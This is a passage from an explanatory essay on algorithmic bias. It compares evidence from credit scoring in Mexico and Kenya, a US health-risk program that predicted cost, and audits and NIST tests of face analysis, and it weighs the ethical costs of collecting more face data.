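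The model used what people had ordered through the app, how they had paid, and details such as the type of phone and email provider. It reached an AUC of 0.752, which fell to 0.709 without the phone and email details and to 0.724 without the delivery orders. Separate models had AUCs of 0.707 for customers with at most two orders and 0.777 for those with at least 27.

This is good evidence for one form of the belief that more data is better. New variables made the predictions more accurate for people whom a conventional score can't assess, and the company planned to use the model. But only people who had used the app benefited, and those who had used it often benefited most.

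Chioda and colleagues also tested separate models for men and women. The single model already included gender, but separate models allowed every other variable to count differently for each gender. For example, if paying in cash signals risk among men but not among women, the women's model can give it no weight.

With a cut-off of 20% predicted risk, the single model approved about 54% of women and the separate models about 58%. The approval rate for men stayed close to 55%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with an AUC of 0.750, and the default rate among approved cardholders rose from 9.8% to 10.2%.

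Chioda and colleagues conclude that separate models improve fairness without a substantial cost. That is right if fairness means more approvals for women, but it is less clear that the single model had misjudged women. The published percentages imply that, for every 1,000 people, the separate models approve roughly 12 more, and 3 or 4 more borrowers default. That implies a default rate above 20% among the extra approvals, although changes in which men the models approved could explain part of it. The women's model was also slightly less accurate for women than the single model.

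Both models were trained only on data from the roughly one-fifth of applicants who had received a card under the company's earlier rules, so they may be less reliable for the women those rules had refused. Mexican law allows lenders to use gender, and since 2021 it has let banks hold smaller reserves against loans to women.

### What borrowers in Kenya reported

Repayment records can't show whether a loan improved someone's life. Smith surveyed 342 users of one Kenyan lending app in April 2024 and collected 234,740 reviews of the app from the Google Play Store.

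Most respondents liked the loans. On a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 a large improvement, they gave an average of 4.4 for hopefulness about the future and 4.1 for financial well-being. About 10% said their financial well-being had got worse. Self-employed women reported larger gains than others in hope, control over money and financial decisions. The survey recorded people's own impressions and had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't borrowed.

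The survey also covered some of the gender differences that lenders had described in interviews. Women's loans averaged $117 and men's $141. About 11% of women and 15% of men said they had defaulted, and 38% of women and 46% of men said they had paid late. All three differences match what the lenders said, but the differences in repayment could be due to chance, and the difference in loan size was only borderline significant. The survey can't show whether the app offered women less or women asked for less.

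In the most worrying result, about 23% of rural women had failed to get a loan offer, compared with 6% of all respondents. But the survey included only about 22 rural women, so the figure represents five people. Once Smith accounted separately for being a woman and living in the countryside, the extra effect of being both was no longer statistically significant.

The reviews provide weak support. Among the 18,799 reviews where Smith could infer the writer's gender from their name, 1.12% of those by women and 0.81% of those by men mentioned being refused. Women may be refused more often, or they may be more likely to write about it.

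The lenders had called their apps fair partly because anyone with a phone can use them. About 31% of survey respondents had no loan, savings account or insurance from a formal institution, so the app does reach some people whom banks don't. But 44% had already borrowed from a formal lender, twice the national rate, and over half had a university degree. The survey invited people through the app, so it missed anyone without a smartphone, the group most obviously unable to use the app. Only about 3% of those invited responded.

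### A health program that predicted cost

US hospitals and insurers use software to find patients who need extra care, such as more appointments and help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program that didn't use race, drawing on records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

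The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The cause was the label the program's developers chose. They wanted to predict who would need care, but trained the program to predict how much each patient would cost. It predicted cost fairly for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

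Cost is a poor measure of need. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The program correctly predicted that the health system would spend less on Black patients, and hospitals treated the lower predictions as a sign of better health.

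Believing that data is objective does not protect against this kind of mistake. The bills were real and the program predicted them well, but the error was in treating them as a measure of illness.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients and variables, changing only the label. The table shows who would be in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
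|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Replacing cost with illness as the label the model predicted nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it ranked highest. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so the choice of label depends on what the hospital wants the scheme to achieve. Cost was the industry's usual label and a reasonable one for a hospital trying to save money.

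The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, about 75 times as many, and found the same bias, so more records would not have fixed the problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. Changing the label to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

News reports and later papers often quote a larger improvement, in which the share of Black patients among those selected automatically rises from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. The simulation shows the size of the problem, but no new label produced that increase.

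Human review didn't solve the problem either. Doctors made many of the final enrollment decisions, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference.

The new label may still make patients who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are, because a chronic illness enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were working on a better measure for a future version.

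### Face analysis after Gender Shades

Face analysis provides the strongest case for collecting more data. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. None of the three misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

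Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two face datasets that researchers commonly used. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so a system could score well overall and still fail on darker-skinned women. Their own test used photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, balanced by gender and skin type.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test after the companies had seen the results. All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM's rate, the worst in the first audit, was still about 17%.

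Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Both products may also have improved since the first audit, but their error rates suggest that public embarrassment pushed the other three companies to act. A company that believes more data will fix bias may therefore still not collect it until someone publishes its error rates.

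### Results from NIST

The US standards institute NIST tests face recognition software from companies around the world. Recognising who someone is differs from guessing their gender. In one-to-one matching, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. In one-to-many matching, it searches a collection of photographs for a face, as when police look for a suspect.

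The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. If pairs showing two different people score higher in one group than in another, the first group will get more false matches at the same threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches for everyone, but the software would then miss more genuine matches.

NIST's 2019 study tested face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for African American and Asian faces as for white faces. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had higher rates of false matches (Price 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face*). A false match in a police search can lead to a false accusation. Some algorithms didn't show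 this disparity, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

Face recognition has improved a great deal since then. Grother, who leads NIST's testing, used one American company's results from 2017 to 2026 to illustrate "broad durable gains", and warned that customers may keep using old versions. If the police use a 2017 algorithm, the people they search for don't benefit from the later improvements.

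NIST still measures differences between groups. For its *FRTE Demographics* table, it sets each algorithm's threshold so that about three in every 100,000 comparisons between strangers produce a false match. It then reports the lowest and highest false match rates across groups defined by region, age and sex, and the ratio of the highest to the lowest. At a rate of three in 100,000, comparing one face with 1.6 million strangers would still produce about 48 false matches, so police searches need a much stricter threshold.

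Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes how the ratio between two groups' error rates can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose one algorithm fails to recognise 0.01% of men and 0.1% of women, while another fails to recognise 2% of men and 3% of women. The first algorithm has a higher ratio, 10 compared with 1.5, but it fails less often for both men and women.

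### How much of the gain came from data?

Better coverage of darker-skinned people probably accounts for a substantial share of the improvement. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, so adding faces doesn't repeat a prejudiced label the way adding data did in the hiring example. The commonly used photo collections also contained few darker-skinned people, so a shortage of examples is a likely cause of the errors.

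NIST's comparison of developers supports this explanation. Algorithms developed in Asia did not show the same large gap in false matches between Asian and white faces. Their developers had probably trained them on more Asian faces. Grother called the result an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may help, but said the study had not examined causes.

The cause of the improvement after *Gender Shades* is harder to identify. Microsoft said in 2018 that it had both expanded its training and testing data and improved the classifier itself. Raji and Buolamwini compared finished products, so they could not separate the effects of these changes. They also reused the photographs from the first audit. A company could have tuned its product to those photographs, in which case the gain on other faces would be smaller.

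It is also hard to tell how much of the long-term gains in NIST's tests came from data. Between 2017 and 2026 developers both improved their models and enlarged their datasets, and NIST tests the software without controlling how companies train it. To measure how much the data contributed, someone would have to train the same model on an old collection and on a more varied one of the same size, then compare the errors for each group. The companies could do this, but their customers only need to know that the new version works.

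### The costs of collecting more faces

Filling the gaps in a face dataset requires photographs of more people. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. The photographs came from Flickr, where photographers had published them under licences that allowed reuse. NBC News reported in March that IBM had not told the people in the pictures. A photographer's permission to copy a photograph doesn't mean the person in it agreed to help train face recognition.

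Later that year, the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google had offered people $5 gift cards in exchange for scans of their faces. Google wanted its phones to recognise people with darker skin. Some workers said managers had told them to approach homeless people and to hide that they were recording. Google suspended the work after the report. Its aim was reasonable, since a phone should recognise all of its owners, but the people whose faces were scanned this way were unlikely to buy the phone.

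Companies can collect pictures of faces ethically. In 2025 Sony published about 10,000 pictures of nearly 2,000 people from around the world, all of whom had consented and been paid. A set this size is useful for finding bias, but developers often train face recognition on millions of pictures. Getting consent for that many would be slow and expensive, and the cost would favour large companies.

A different objection is that better accuracy can make a harmful system more harmful. In April 2019 the New York Times reported that Chinese authorities were using face recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Adding Uyghur faces to the training data would reduce errors and so make the tracking more effective. Similarly, people who object to police scanning protesters' faces are concerned about protesters being recognised, so eliminating errors would make the problem worse.

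Defenders of face recognition can reply that police will use it anyway, and that its errors harm people. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software wrongly matched his licence photograph to pictures of a shoplifter. Fewer false matches would mean fewer arrests like his. This is a strong reason to improve software that police already use, but it does little to justify giving the software to more police.

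Some companies changed what they sold. In June 2020 IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon paused police use of its product. Two years later Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features that guessed people's gender, age or emotions, because of the risk of stereotyping and discrimination. By then the gender feature's error rate for darker-skinned women had been below 2% for years.
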